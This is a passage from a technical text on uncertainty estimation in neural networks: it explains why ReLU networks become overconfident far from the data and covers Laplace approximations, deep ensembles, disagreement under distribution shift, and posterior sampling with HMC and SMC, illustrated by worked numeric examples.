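Some other designs don't become arbitrarily confident far from the data. A radial basis function network builds its logits from bumps centred on the training examples. These fade to zero far away, so the logits become equal and the prediction becomes uniform. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a network for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Confidence then can't get arbitrarily close to 1, although a gap of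 7 between logits is already enough for a confident error. Batch normalisation doesn't bound the logits, because it uses scales set during training.

### Averaging over a Gaussian posterior

A MAP estimate has a single slope along each ray, even if the training data leave that slope very uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, study what happens when a Gaussian distribution over the weights replaces the single setting. They obtain the Gaussian with the Laplace approximation, which turns a trained network into an approximate Bayesian one in five steps:

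1. Train the network as usual to get the MAP estimate $\hat w$.
2. Approximate the log posterior near $\hat w$ by a quadratic. It has no linear term because the gradient is zero at a peak:

$$\log p(w\mid D)\approx\log p(\hat w\mid D)-\tfrac12(w-\hat w)^\top H\,(w-\hat w)$$

3. Take the exponential, which gives a Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $\Sigma=H^{-1}$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, measures how sharply the posterior falls away in each direction. A Gaussian prior with variance $s_0^2$ contributes $1/s_0^2$ in every direction and the data contribute the rest, so the variance stays at $s_0^2$ in any direction that the data don't constrain.
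4. Treat the logit $f_w(x)$ as linear in the weights around $\hat w$. The logit then has a Gaussian distribution with mean $m=f_{\hat w}(x)$ and variance $v=d^\top\Sigma d$, where $d$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights.
5. Average the class probabilities over this distribution.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries. Researchers either simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer and keep the earlier layers fixed. In the last-layer version, step 4 involves no approximation because the logit is exactly linear in that layer's weights. Kristiadi and colleagues timed predictions for the CIFAR-10 test images at 1.2 seconds with the MAP network, 1.7 seconds with the last-layer version and 151 seconds with a version that covered all the layers.

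With two classes, step 5 has a simple approximate answer. The required average is $\int\sigma(a)\,\mathcal N(a\mid m,v)\,da$, which has no closed form. The logistic function $\sigma(a)$ is close to $\Phi(\lambda a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and $\lambda=\sqrt{\pi/8}$ makes the two curves equally steep at zero. If $\varepsilon$ is a standard Gaussian variable, $\Phi(\lambda a)$ is the probability that $\varepsilon-\lambda a$ is negative. Averaged over $a$, the difference $\varepsilon-\lambda a$ is itself Gaussian, with mean $-\lambda m$ and variance $1+\lambda^2v$. The average is therefore $\Phi\bigl(\lambda m/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2v}\bigr)$, and converting back to the logistic function gives

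$$p\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

Uncertainty about the weights shrinks the logit towards zero but never changes its sign. The predicted class, and hence the accuracy, stays the same.

Suppose the logit at distance $r$ along a ray is $wr$, where the slope $w$ has mean 2 and variance 4. The logit then has mean $2r$ and variance $4r^2$, so the averaged confidence is $\sigma\bigl(2r/\sqrt{1+\pi r^2/2}\bigr)$.

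| Distance $r$ | MAP confidence | Averaged confidence | MAP entropy (nats) | Averaged entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 10 | about $1-2\times10^{-9}$ | 0.83 | about 0 | 0.45 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.45 |

Averaging caps confidence near 0.83 but doesn't make it fall with distance. The averaged prediction is slightly more certain at distance 10 than at distance 1. The cap appears because the logit's mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to $r$, so their ratio stops changing.

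Far from the data, every slope gives a probability of almost exactly 0 or 1, so the true average approaches the share of the posterior with a positive slope. For this Gaussian the share is 0.84, close to the formula's 0.83. The average stays below 1 only because the slopes disagree in sign, and the same is true of an ensemble of saturated networks.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove a general version for two-class ReLU networks, using the approximate formula. If only the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the far-away confidence is at most

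$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. They prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the layers. In the one-weight example the bound is exactly the limit in the table. In a large network it can be very loose. If $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is 10 and the smallest variance is 0.01, the bound differs from 1 by about $10^{-69}$, which leaves plenty of room for confident errors.

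Raising the prior variance $s_0^2$ lowers confidence both far from the data and on familiar inputs, while setting it to zero recovers the MAP prediction. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore tuned it after training to keep the likelihood high on familiar images and the entropy high on uniform noise. Because the tuning used noise, their tests on scaled-up noise are easier than tests on an unforeseen kind of input would be.

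They multiplied noise images by 2,000 and measured the average confidence of multi-class networks, which the theorem doesn't cover:

| Training data | MAP | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers (Kronecker-factored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

The last-layer method did very well on three datasets and failed almost completely on MNIST. Its gains were smaller on ordinary unfamiliar images. When a CIFAR-10 network was shown house numbers, the method cut average confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC for detecting them rose only from 0.958 to 0.964. The method changed the scale of the confidences much more than their ranking.

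Hoffmann and Klein used the last-layer method on their Alzheimer's data, training on scans from 2005 to 2008 and testing on scans from 2016 to 2025. They report substantially better long-term predictions than the same model made without averaging. The later test sets contain only 103 observations in total, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Making the variance grow faster

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) aims to bring confidence down to 0.5 far from the data, rather than only capping it. In the formula for $p$, the numerator grows like $r$ and the denominator grows like the square root of the variance. The ratio is therefore constant when the variance is proportional to $r^2$, but if the variance grew like $r^3$, the ratio would shrink like $1/\sqrt r$ and the probability would approach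 0.5.

Variance grows only quadratically because a network has finitely many ReLUs. Imagine units along a line, each switching on at its own point $c$ and contributing $(x-c)$ times a random weight. Beyond the last switching point no new units come on, and the variance of the sum is quadratic in $x$. With infinitely many units spread evenly from 0 outwards, new ones keep switching on as $x$ increases. If $s^2$ is the weight variance per unit of length, the total is

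$$\int_0^x s^2(x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{s^2x^3}{3}$$

Nobody has to train or store these units. Together they define a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) whose variance has a simple formula. The method computes this variance for each input and adds zero-mean Gaussian noise with that variance to the logits of an already trained Bayesian network. The added variance is negligible near the origin, so the data must first be centred and scaled to lie there. Kristiadi and colleagues prove, again using a linearised network and a version of the approximate formula, that the probability of each of $K$ classes then tends to $1/K$ along every ray.

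Adding a variance of $0.1r^3$ to the earlier example leaves the averaged confidence almost unchanged at 0.78 when $r=1$ and lowers it from 0.83 to 0.81 when $r=10$. The confidence is 0.70 at $r=100$ and 0.58 at $r=1{,}000$. Uncertainty becomes maximal in the limit, but with these numbers it approaches that maximum slowly.

Because the effect near the data is so small, Kristiadi and colleagues also added the extra variance in the network's hidden layers, where an image whose pixels look ordinary may lie far from the training images. They tested this on detecting unfamiliar images, with the threshold set for a 95% true positive rate. On MNIST, the change lowered the false positive rate from the last-layer Laplace method's 24.8% to 3.9%. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell only from 29.8% to 29.6%, but it reached 24.2% when they also used noise images to tune the extra variance. Tuning on noise made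 calibration on familiar images slightly worse. A deep ensemble had false positive rates of 23.0% on MNIST and 51.0% on CIFAR-10.

### Confident errors close to the data

Most tests of distribution shift don't move inputs outwards along a ray. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a blurred or rotated photograph can't have values 2,000 times larger than those of a training image, and Hein and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Even when they clipped their scaled noise back to valid pixel values, however, ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

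Under common kinds of shift, networks often become less confident, the opposite of what the theorem describes. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, compared networks on eight datasets with shifts such as corrupted photographs, sketches and reviews by new writers. As the inputs became easier to tell apart from the training data, the predictions moved towards the best constant answer, which is the best a model could give if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this answer is the frequency of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it gives each a probability of 10%.

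Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the activations. Unfamiliar inputs matched the weights less well, so their signals shrank in the later layers and the network's constant terms dominated its output. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about lengthening an input without changing its direction, whereas rotating a digit changes its direction and leaves its length about the same. Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this tendency, including adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to fool the network, and they don't claim to know exactly when the tendency holds.

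In experiments by Hein and colleagues, a network trained on MNIST digits had an average confidence of 0.82 on letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing, 0.49 on grey photographs and 0.46 on noise. Confidence was highest on the inputs that most resembled digits, so distance from the data can't explain the network's confidence on letters.

A better explanation for such errors is that the shift moves an input along a feature the network relies on. Suppose a classifier separates cows from camels by shape, which is $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and background, which is $+2$ for grass and $-2$ for sand. In training, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. With about 150 training images and a prior variance of 1, the MAP weights are 1 for shape and 2 for background. A cow on grass has a logit of $1+4=5$, so the classifier predicts "cow" with probability 0.993. A cow on sand has a logit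 of $1-4=-3$, so the classifier predicts "camel" with probability 0.95.

The shape and the background both have ordinary values that appeared many times in training, and only their combination is new. Training also favours large logits, which makes the error worse. Doubling the weights would improve the training loss but raise the wrong answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.998. The error doesn't depend on the ReLU, so a network with bounded logits could make the same mistake.

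Bayesian averaging gives limited help in this example. The training images never separate shape from background, so the data leave one combination of the two weights unconstrained and its variance stays at 1. The Laplace formula then lowers the probability of "camel" from 0.95 to 0.88, and the answer is still wrong. A larger prior variance would lower the probability further. If the training set had contained some mislabelled or unusual images that made background look more reliable than shape, the posterior would have been narrower and the correction smaller. Experiments with spurious features have tested whether a realistic posterior contains enough disagreement of this kind.

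### Repairs that keep a single network

Hein and colleagues reduced confidence far from the training data without averaging, by training networks to be unsure about noise. Half of each training batch was ordinary images and half was noise, made from random pixels or from training images with their pixels shuffled, then blurred. On the noise, the loss penalised the highest class probability. In a stronger version, they first searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point where the network was most confident, and penalised the confidence there.

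For CIFAR-10, both versions reduced average confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10, the value for a uniform prediction, without hurting accuracy. On noise images chosen by an adversarial search, the simple version still gave a confidence of 0.985, while the stronger version gave 0.11. The stronger version also reduced confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, but confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much like those in CIFAR-10. Training on noise therefore lowered confidence on noise and some other images but left it high on unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs.

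The trained networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem holds for them. On CIFAR-10, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. On MNIST it rose to $3\times10^{15}$, which is safe for practical purposes, and on CIFAR-100 it didn't change.

Rashid and colleagues instead add a class for "none of these" and make its logit grow faster than the others. If $G(x)$ is the vector of features before the last layer, the ordinary logits are linear in $G(x)$, and the extra one is

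$$z_{K+1}(x)=w_{K+1}\cdot G(x)^2+b_{K+1}$$

where the square applies to each feature separately and all the weights in $w_{K+1}$ are positive. Along almost every ray the features of a ReLU network grow linearly, so the extra logit grows quadratically and eventually wins. Its probability tends to 1, and the probabilities of the original classes tend to 0. A plain "none of these" class has no such guarantee. Neither has outlier exposure, a common method that trains a network to give uniform predictions on a collection of unrelated images. Rashid and colleagues show its confidence first falling and then rising again as inputs move away from the data.

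The guarantee includes no distance at which the extra class takes over. If the leading class has a logit of $2r$ and the extra class has $0.1r^2$, the network stays confident in the leading class at $r=10$, where the gap is 10, and changes its answer only beyond $r=20$. Closer to the data, detection depends on the auxiliary images that Rashid and colleagues use to train the extra class, and these can't represent every shift that will occur in use. The method would not detect the cow on sand. Its features are 1 and −2, and those of a cow on grass are 1 and 2, so their squares are identical and the extra class has the same logit for both.

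## Why an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer

An ensemble's predictive entropy is the average entropy of its members plus their disagreement. It is near zero exactly when the members are confident and agree, even if they agree on a wrong class. Far from the training data, single ReLU networks can become almost certain. When they do, the ensemble's uncertainty depends almost entirely on their disagreement.

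Suppose the members are saturated, meaning that each gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1. Suppose also that, on a particular shifted input, each network independently has a 0.9 chance of predicting the same wrong class. Five networks all predict that class with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, and ten do so with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. When they all predict it, the ensemble's predictive entropy is almost 0.

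A larger ensemble is less often unanimous, but a single disagreeing network also raises its entropy less. A four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.50 nats, and a nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.33. A rule that accepts every answer with entropy below 0.4 nats would therefore accept nine-to-one splits but not four-to-one splits. It would accept the wrong answer from five networks 59% of the time and from ten networks 74% of the time. With a very large number of networks, the entropy settles near 0.33 nats, and the rule almost always accepts the wrong answer.

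For a fixed input and training set, the networks' errors are independent because each network has its own random initialization and batch order. The training data and anything else the networks share determine the probability that each is wrong, which averages 0.9 but varies between inputs. If it is 1.0 for half the inputs and 0.8 for the other half, the average is still 0.9, but five networks are unanimously wrong on 66% of the inputs instead of 59%.

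### What the members share

The earlier classifier of cows and camels gave a cow on sand a 0.95 probability of being a camel, and an ensemble of such classifiers would do the same. The classifier is linear and uses weight decay, so its training loss has a single minimum, and training reaches it from every random start. Five hundred members would all give 0.95, so the ensemble's epistemic entropy would be 0.

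Without weight decay, gradient descent moves the weights only along the line through the training images' features, (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the component of the random starting weights perpendicular to that line never changes. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, this component gives the logit of the cow on sand a standard deviation of about 0.18, far too little to change the sign of a logit of −3. The posterior with a prior variance of 1 gives the same logit a standard deviation of about 1.8, which is why the Laplace average lowered the probability of "camel" to 0.88.

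Deep networks have many minima, so training from different starting weights produces different functions. De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* that ordinary training samples too narrow a range of these functions. Weight decay and small starting weights favour networks with small weights, and leave out networks with large weights that fit the data equally well but may extrapolate differently. Researchers also usually choose training settings by the NLL on familiar validation data, which doesn't reward ensemble members for disagreeing on unfamiliar data.

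The "two moons" dataset, whose points form two interlocking crescents in the plane, illustrates this. The members of a deep ensemble all divided the plane roughly in half, so they agreed in the upper left and lower right, where there were no training points. Monte Carlo dropout did the same.

### The dispute over Bayesian averaging

Training more networks removes the luck involved in having only five or ten, but it doesn't turn the ensemble into a posterior average. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, writes out the limit. If $t(w)$ is the distribution of trained weights over random starts and batch orders, then as $M$ grows

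$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)\;\longrightarrow\;\int p(y\mid x,w)\,t(w)\,dw$$

Bayesian model averaging uses the posterior $p(w\mid D)$ instead of $t(w)$. The two distributions can differ a lot, because $t(w)$ depends on the optimiser, its step size and when training stops, none of which appears in Bayes' rule.

Wilson and Izmailov nevertheless regard deep ensembles as approximate Bayesian averaging. The Bayesian average is an integral, usually estimated by drawing samples from the posterior. They argue that an accurate prediction needs neither posterior samples nor even a faithful approximation to the posterior. Samples that represent similar functions add little to the average, so a few networks from different regions of weight space may estimate the integral better. They report that ensembles can come closer to the Bayesian prediction than standard Bayesian approximations do, and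 they propose MultiSWAG, which also averages over the weights around each solution.

Whether a deep ensemble counts as Bayesian depends on the definition. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) treats averaging over weights, instead of optimising them, as the distinguishing feature of Bayesian methods, and gives the prior and Bayes' rule a lesser role. An ensemble easily meets this definition. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes the approximation more exactly as replacing the posterior with an average of point masses at local MAP estimates. Each point mass has the same weight, even if one lies in a region with far more posterior probability than another.

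Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain the success of ensembles without treating the members as posterior samples. They first show that, for a large number of training examples $n$, the Bayesian epistemic entropy at an input is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the variance that the model's estimate of $p_k$ would have across fresh training sets. One can estimate this variance with the bootstrap, which retrains the model on randomly reweighted copies of the training set. Jain and Bates prove that the resulting estimate of epistemic entropy converges to the Bayesian value.

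With neural networks, the random seed also affects each bootstrap model, so the estimate splits into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to the seed. A deep ensemble varies only the seed. To measure both parts, Jain and Bates trained one ensemble on the full data and another on each reweighted copy, which takes 110 networks when the ensembles have ten members. They fitted lines through the origin to compare the sizes of the parts across test inputs:

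| Dataset | Data part relative to seed part | Ensemble's epistemic entropy relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed part was larger on all four datasets, and ensembles captured most of it. This is good evidence that an ensemble's disagreement isn't arbitrary, but its link to the Bayesian value depends on strong assumptions. The model must contain the true labelling rule, and the data must be plentiful and identify the weights. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions about the model and its weights are doubtful for deep networks.

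The assumption most likely to fail under shift is identification, which means that the training data determine the weights. The cow and camel photographs don't determine separate weights for shape and background, and reweighting the photographs doesn't help, because cows stand on grass in every reweighted copy. Networks trained from different seeds or on different copies therefore don't disagree much about the cow on sand, whereas networks sampled from the posterior do.

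If ensembles approximate Bayesian model averaging, their uncertainty should grow on shifted inputs wherever the training data leave the answer open, and ensembles that cover more of the plausible functions should give better uncertainty estimates. On the frequentist account, disagreement measures how much the answer depends on the seed, so a shifted input will look safe if every seed gives the same answer, even a wrong one.

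### Does an ensemble beat one larger network?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether shift itself increases disagreement. They trained five copies of each network design, using ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The shifted test sets were newly collected versions of the two datasets, a set of similar pictures from another source, and corrupted images, all with the same classes as the training data.

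They measured a model's uncertainty by one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities, which splits in the same way as entropy:

$$1-\sum_k\bar p_k^2=\frac1M\sum_m\Bigl(1-\sum_k p_{m,k}^2\Bigr)+\sum_k\mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,k})$$

The last term, the disagreement, was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, as earlier work had found. But when Abe and colleagues compared images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference was only a few percentage points, or not statistically significant, for every ensemble and dataset. Disagreement had risen because the individual networks had become less certain.

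This matters for confident errors because they occur where individual networks are certain. On familiar images, confident members mostly agree and are mostly right. The comparison suggests that they agree about as much on shifted images, where more answers are wrong. In a separate demonstration, exact Bayesian inference did give more variance on shifted inputs, even after allowing for noise. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members shouldn't be treated as true posterior samples, but take no position on whether ensembles count as approximate Bayesian averaging.

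They next compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score (here without the division by $K$) of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, the newly collected version. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the shifted set, about as high as expected between two equally good ensembles. An ensemble's gain on the Brier score over its average member is exactly the variance term above, so in this test the members disagreed mostly on images where a bigger network would also do better.

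Finally, they asked whether ensembles hold up under shift better than their in-distribution performance predicts. Across single networks, accuracy on shifted images rises almost linearly with accuracy on familiar ones. They plotted the ensembles alongside 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks from earlier studies. The coefficients of the lines fitted to ensembles and to single networks differed by at most 1%. There was no discernible difference between the trends for NLL or the Brier score either. Combining four networks of different designs but similar accuracy didn't help.

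Abe and colleagues accept that an ensemble beats its own members, and they note that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. They compare the ensemble with a single network that is better than its members, which many papers don't do. The comparison doesn't cover inputs from novel classes, so the ensemble's advantage over Monte Carlo dropout on unfamiliar letters, found in the original ensemble experiments, still stands.

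### Less disagreement in larger models

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that disagreement within an ensemble often shrinks as the networks get larger, even though a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten small networks, with two hidden layers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and varied the width of the layers and the number of training images. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout.

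On MNIST, epistemic entropy fell as the networks became wider, though accuracy didn't suffer. On CIFAR-10, it was low for wide networks with little training data, where theory predicts a peak. Fellaji and Pennerath also used the epistemic entropy of the CIFAR-10 networks to detect house numbers. Detection worked well for wide networks trained on plenty of data. For wide networks with few training images, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the networks tended to disagree less about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC also fell below 0.5 for narrow networks with many training images, which Fellaji and Pennerath couldn't explain.

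Kirsch offers a possible explanation based on ensembles of ensembles. If several large ensembles are each treated as a single model, they all give nearly the same prediction, because each is already close to the average over training randomness. The epistemic entropy between them therefore approaches 0. Kirsch confirmed this with 24 ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them on images of house numbers collapsed, and the AUROC for using that disagreement to detect those images slowly worsened. A wide network may average over many internal parts in a similar way, which Kirsch calls implicit ensembling.

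A fall in epistemic entropy doesn't by itself produce more confident errors. Consider again the saturated networks that pick the wrong class with probability 0.9. A very large ensemble of them has a predictive entropy of 0.33 nats, all of it epistemic. If we first group the networks into large ensembles and treat each group as a member, each group predicts (0.9, 0.1), so the predictive entropy is still 0.33 nats but the epistemic entropy between groups is 0. The networks' disagreement is now inside the groups, so it counts as average member entropy. Someone who watches only epistemic entropy would therefore miss a warning that predictive entropy still gives.

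The experiments on wide single networks are less clear than those on explicit ensembles. In Kirsch's tests on MNIST, widening the networks reduced epistemic entropy and left accuracy stable. The entropy scores shrank but kept their order, and detection of clothing pictures improved slightly. Kirsch also recovered some disagreement by splitting large trained networks into smaller sub-models. This fits the idea of implicit ensembling, but Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations could explain the results.

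### Ensembles of graph networks

Disagreement can be small for reasons unrelated to size. A graph neural network makes predictions about items connected by links, such as sensors on a road network or atoms in a molecule. The common message-passing type repeatedly combines each item's features with those of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested standard ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets.

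Vieira and colleagues measured how much more probability (or probability density, in regression) the ensemble gave to the true answers than a single network did. In classification the gain was below 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known computer vision studies. In regression, where the networks predict a number, it was typically about 5% and at most about 14%. Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results. To test for covariate shift, they trained on the parts of two graphs where neighbours had few links to each other and tested on the densely linked parts. Performance dropped sharply, with average precision falling from 0.617 to 0.474 on the classification dataset. The gain from ensembling stayed below 1% on that dataset and below 3% on the regression dataset.

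The clearest failure was on a benchmark of traffic speeds called PEMS:

| Method | NLL | Average error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Same constant prediction everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant, but its NLL was far worse because it was so overconfident. The Bayesian network did much better with the same general design, though Vieira and colleagues had to use a smaller version. A Gaussian process suits this task particularly well, since traffic speed varies smoothly along roads.

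The members had found different weights that represented almost the same function. When the researchers averaged the members' weights into one network, it generally did worse than a single member, which wouldn't happen if the weights had been close together. They trace the agreement to smoothing. Message passing makes the predictions $z_i$ and $z_j$ of linked items similar, so it tends to keep the sum of $(z_i-z_j)^2$ over all links small. If every member also fits the labelled items exactly, the total variance between members satisfies

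$$V\le\frac{\rho-E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Here $\rho$ is an upper limit on the expected value of that sum, $E_{\min}$ is the smallest sum that fits the labels, and $\lambda$ is larger when unlabelled items are strongly connected to labelled ones.

The smallest case is a chain of three items with the labels 0 and 1 at its ends. The smoothest prediction for the middle item is 0.5, which gives $E_{\min}=0.25+0.25=0.5$. The middle item has two links to labelled items, so $\lambda=2$. If training keeps the expected sum at or below 0.58, the members' predictions for the middle item have a variance of at most 0.04, or a standard deviation of at most 0.2.

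The bound fits the finding that the largest gain in regression came on a graph whose linked items tend to differ. It can't explain why the Bayesian network beat the ensemble on PEMS, because it doesn't account for how training works. Vieira and colleagues suggest that Bayesian sampling spreads predictions around one solution, while the separate training runs all end at nearly the same function. They think choosing the best of several trained networks on validation data might keep most of the ensemble's benefit while running only one network.

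### Training or editing for disagreement

If ordinary training produces too little disagreement, some methods try to add it by penalising agreement on artificial unfamiliar inputs, but these may not resemble the unfamiliar inputs the ensemble later receives. Other methods push the members' weights apart. This can fail, as the graph networks show, because members with distant weights may still make the same predictions.

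De Mathelin and colleagues widen the distribution of weights as far as the training data allow. Their method, MaxWEnt, starts from a network that fits the data well and learns how much random noise to add to its weights. If $q$ is the resulting distribution and $L(w)$ the training loss, it minimises

$$\mathbb E_{q}[L(w)]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_q[-\ln q(w)]$$

The second expectation is the entropy of the weights, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the networks more varied but raises the training loss. A standard Bayesian approximation also rewards this entropy but, unlike MaxWEnt, includes a term for the prior that usually pulls the weights towards zero.

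The noise becomes largest on weights attached to units that are nearly inactive on the training data, because changing those weights hardly affects the loss. When an unfamiliar input activates such a unit, the sampled networks give very different answers. On the two moons, uncertainty rose quickly outside the crescents, including in the corners where the ensemble had been certain. De Mathelin and colleagues report that MaxWEnt was among the three best methods in every configuration of a benchmark that compared it with more than thirty other methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

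Noise of this kind may still fail to reveal an unfamiliar combination of familiar features. If the shape weight and the background weight have independent noise with variances $a$ and $b$, the logit has variance $a+4b$ for both a cow on grass and a cow on sand. Detecting the new combination requires noise that raises one weight as it lowers the other.

Perturb-and-Correct, a method from Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, makes changes of this kind to a network that has already been trained:

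1. Add random noise to the weights of a hidden layer.
2. Run some of the training inputs through the changed layer.
3. Refit the next layer by least squares so that its outputs on those inputs are as close as possible to the original ones.
4. Repeat with new noise for each member, and average the members' predictions.

In the cow example, shape and background can be the outputs of a hidden layer, with 1 and 2 as the weights of the next layer. If noise halves the background output, a cow on grass changes from (1, 2) to (1, 1), and its logit drops from 5 to 3. The smallest weight change that restores the logit to 5 gives weights of 2 and 3. A cow on sand is now (1, −1) and has a logit of −1 instead of −3, so the probability of "camel" falls from 0.95 to 0.73. If the noise instead increases the background output by half, the corrected weights are 0.8 and 1.4, and the probability rises to 0.97.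 All these networks give identical predictions on the training images, and they all answer "camel" for a cow on sand, though with different probabilities.

Quint compared the method with a deep ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10, using predictive entropy to detect images from classes absent from the training data. "Near" images came from datasets of similar photographs, and "far" images came from datasets of other kinds of images, such as digits and textures. The false positive rate is measured at a 95% true positive rate.

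| | Perturb-and-Correct | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| AUROC, near | 0.916 | 0.911 |
| False positive rate, near | 33.1% | 40.4% |
| AUROC, far | 0.951 | 0.946 |
| False positive rate, far | 18.2% | 19.5% |

The method detected unfamiliar images slightly better but did not keep the ensemble's gain in accuracy. Its large advantage is training time. The original network took 8,010 seconds to train and the edited copies added at most about 100 seconds, whereas training 50 separate networks would take about 400,500 seconds. With either method, running 50 members takes a little over 7 milliseconds per image.

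On ImageNet, Quint applied the method to a pretrained vision transformer, a more recent type of image classifier. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.8%, while ECE improved from 0.091 to 0.054. The AUROC for near images was 0.765, compared with 0.725 when Quint added the same noise without the correction. Measuring how far an image's internal features lay from those of the training images gave a higher AUROC, 0.788, without an ensemble.

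Ensemble members don't always disagree more under shift. If the effect of the noise on a shifted input can be predicted from its effect on the training inputs, the correction removes it there too, and the members agree. In one study, networks predicted the next body state of simulated robots. Disagreement detected unfamiliar movements with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for three of the robots, but the AUROC for a humanoid robot was 0.343, which means the members tended to agree more on random movements than on familiar ones.

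## Small experiments comparing MAP, ensembles and posterior sampling

If a network is small enough to sample its posterior with a manageable amount of compute, the samples can show how much uncertainty an ensemble misses. Liang and colleagues sampled the posterior on three tasks, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and sequential Monte Carlo, and compared the samples with a MAP network and a deep ensemble.

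### How the samplers work

HMC treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is $U(w)=-\ln[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)]$, so probable weights lie in the valleys. Each new sample takes three steps:

1. Give the ball a random push, a momentum $q$ drawn from a standard Gaussian with one entry per weight.
2. Follow its motion for a number of small "leapfrog" steps of size $\varepsilon$. Each one updates the momentum, the position and the momentum again:

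$$q\leftarrow q-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\varepsilon q,\qquad q\leftarrow q-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$$

3. Compare the energy $E=U(w)+\tfrac12\lVert q\rVert^2$ before and after. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1,e^{E_{\text{old}}-E_{\text{new}}})$, and otherwise keep the old ones.

Exact motion would conserve the energy, so the third step only corrects the error from simulating the motion in finite steps. For example, a single weight with $U(w)=w^2/2$ might start at $w=1$ with a momentum of 0.5. One leapfrog step of size 0.5 moves the weight to 1.125 and raises the energy from 0.625 to 0.633, so HMC accepts the move with probability 0.99. Ordinary training uses the same gradient but only goes downhill, whereas the random pushes keep HMC moving around the valley.

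Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) moves a population of $N$ weight settings, called particles, gradually from the prior to the posterior. It uses intermediate distributions proportional to $p(D\mid w)^{\lambda}p(w)$, where $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1:

1. Draw $N$ particles from the prior.
2. Raise $\lambda$ to $\lambda'$ and score each particle by $p(D\mid w)^{\lambda'-\lambda}$. Rescale the scores to sum to 1.
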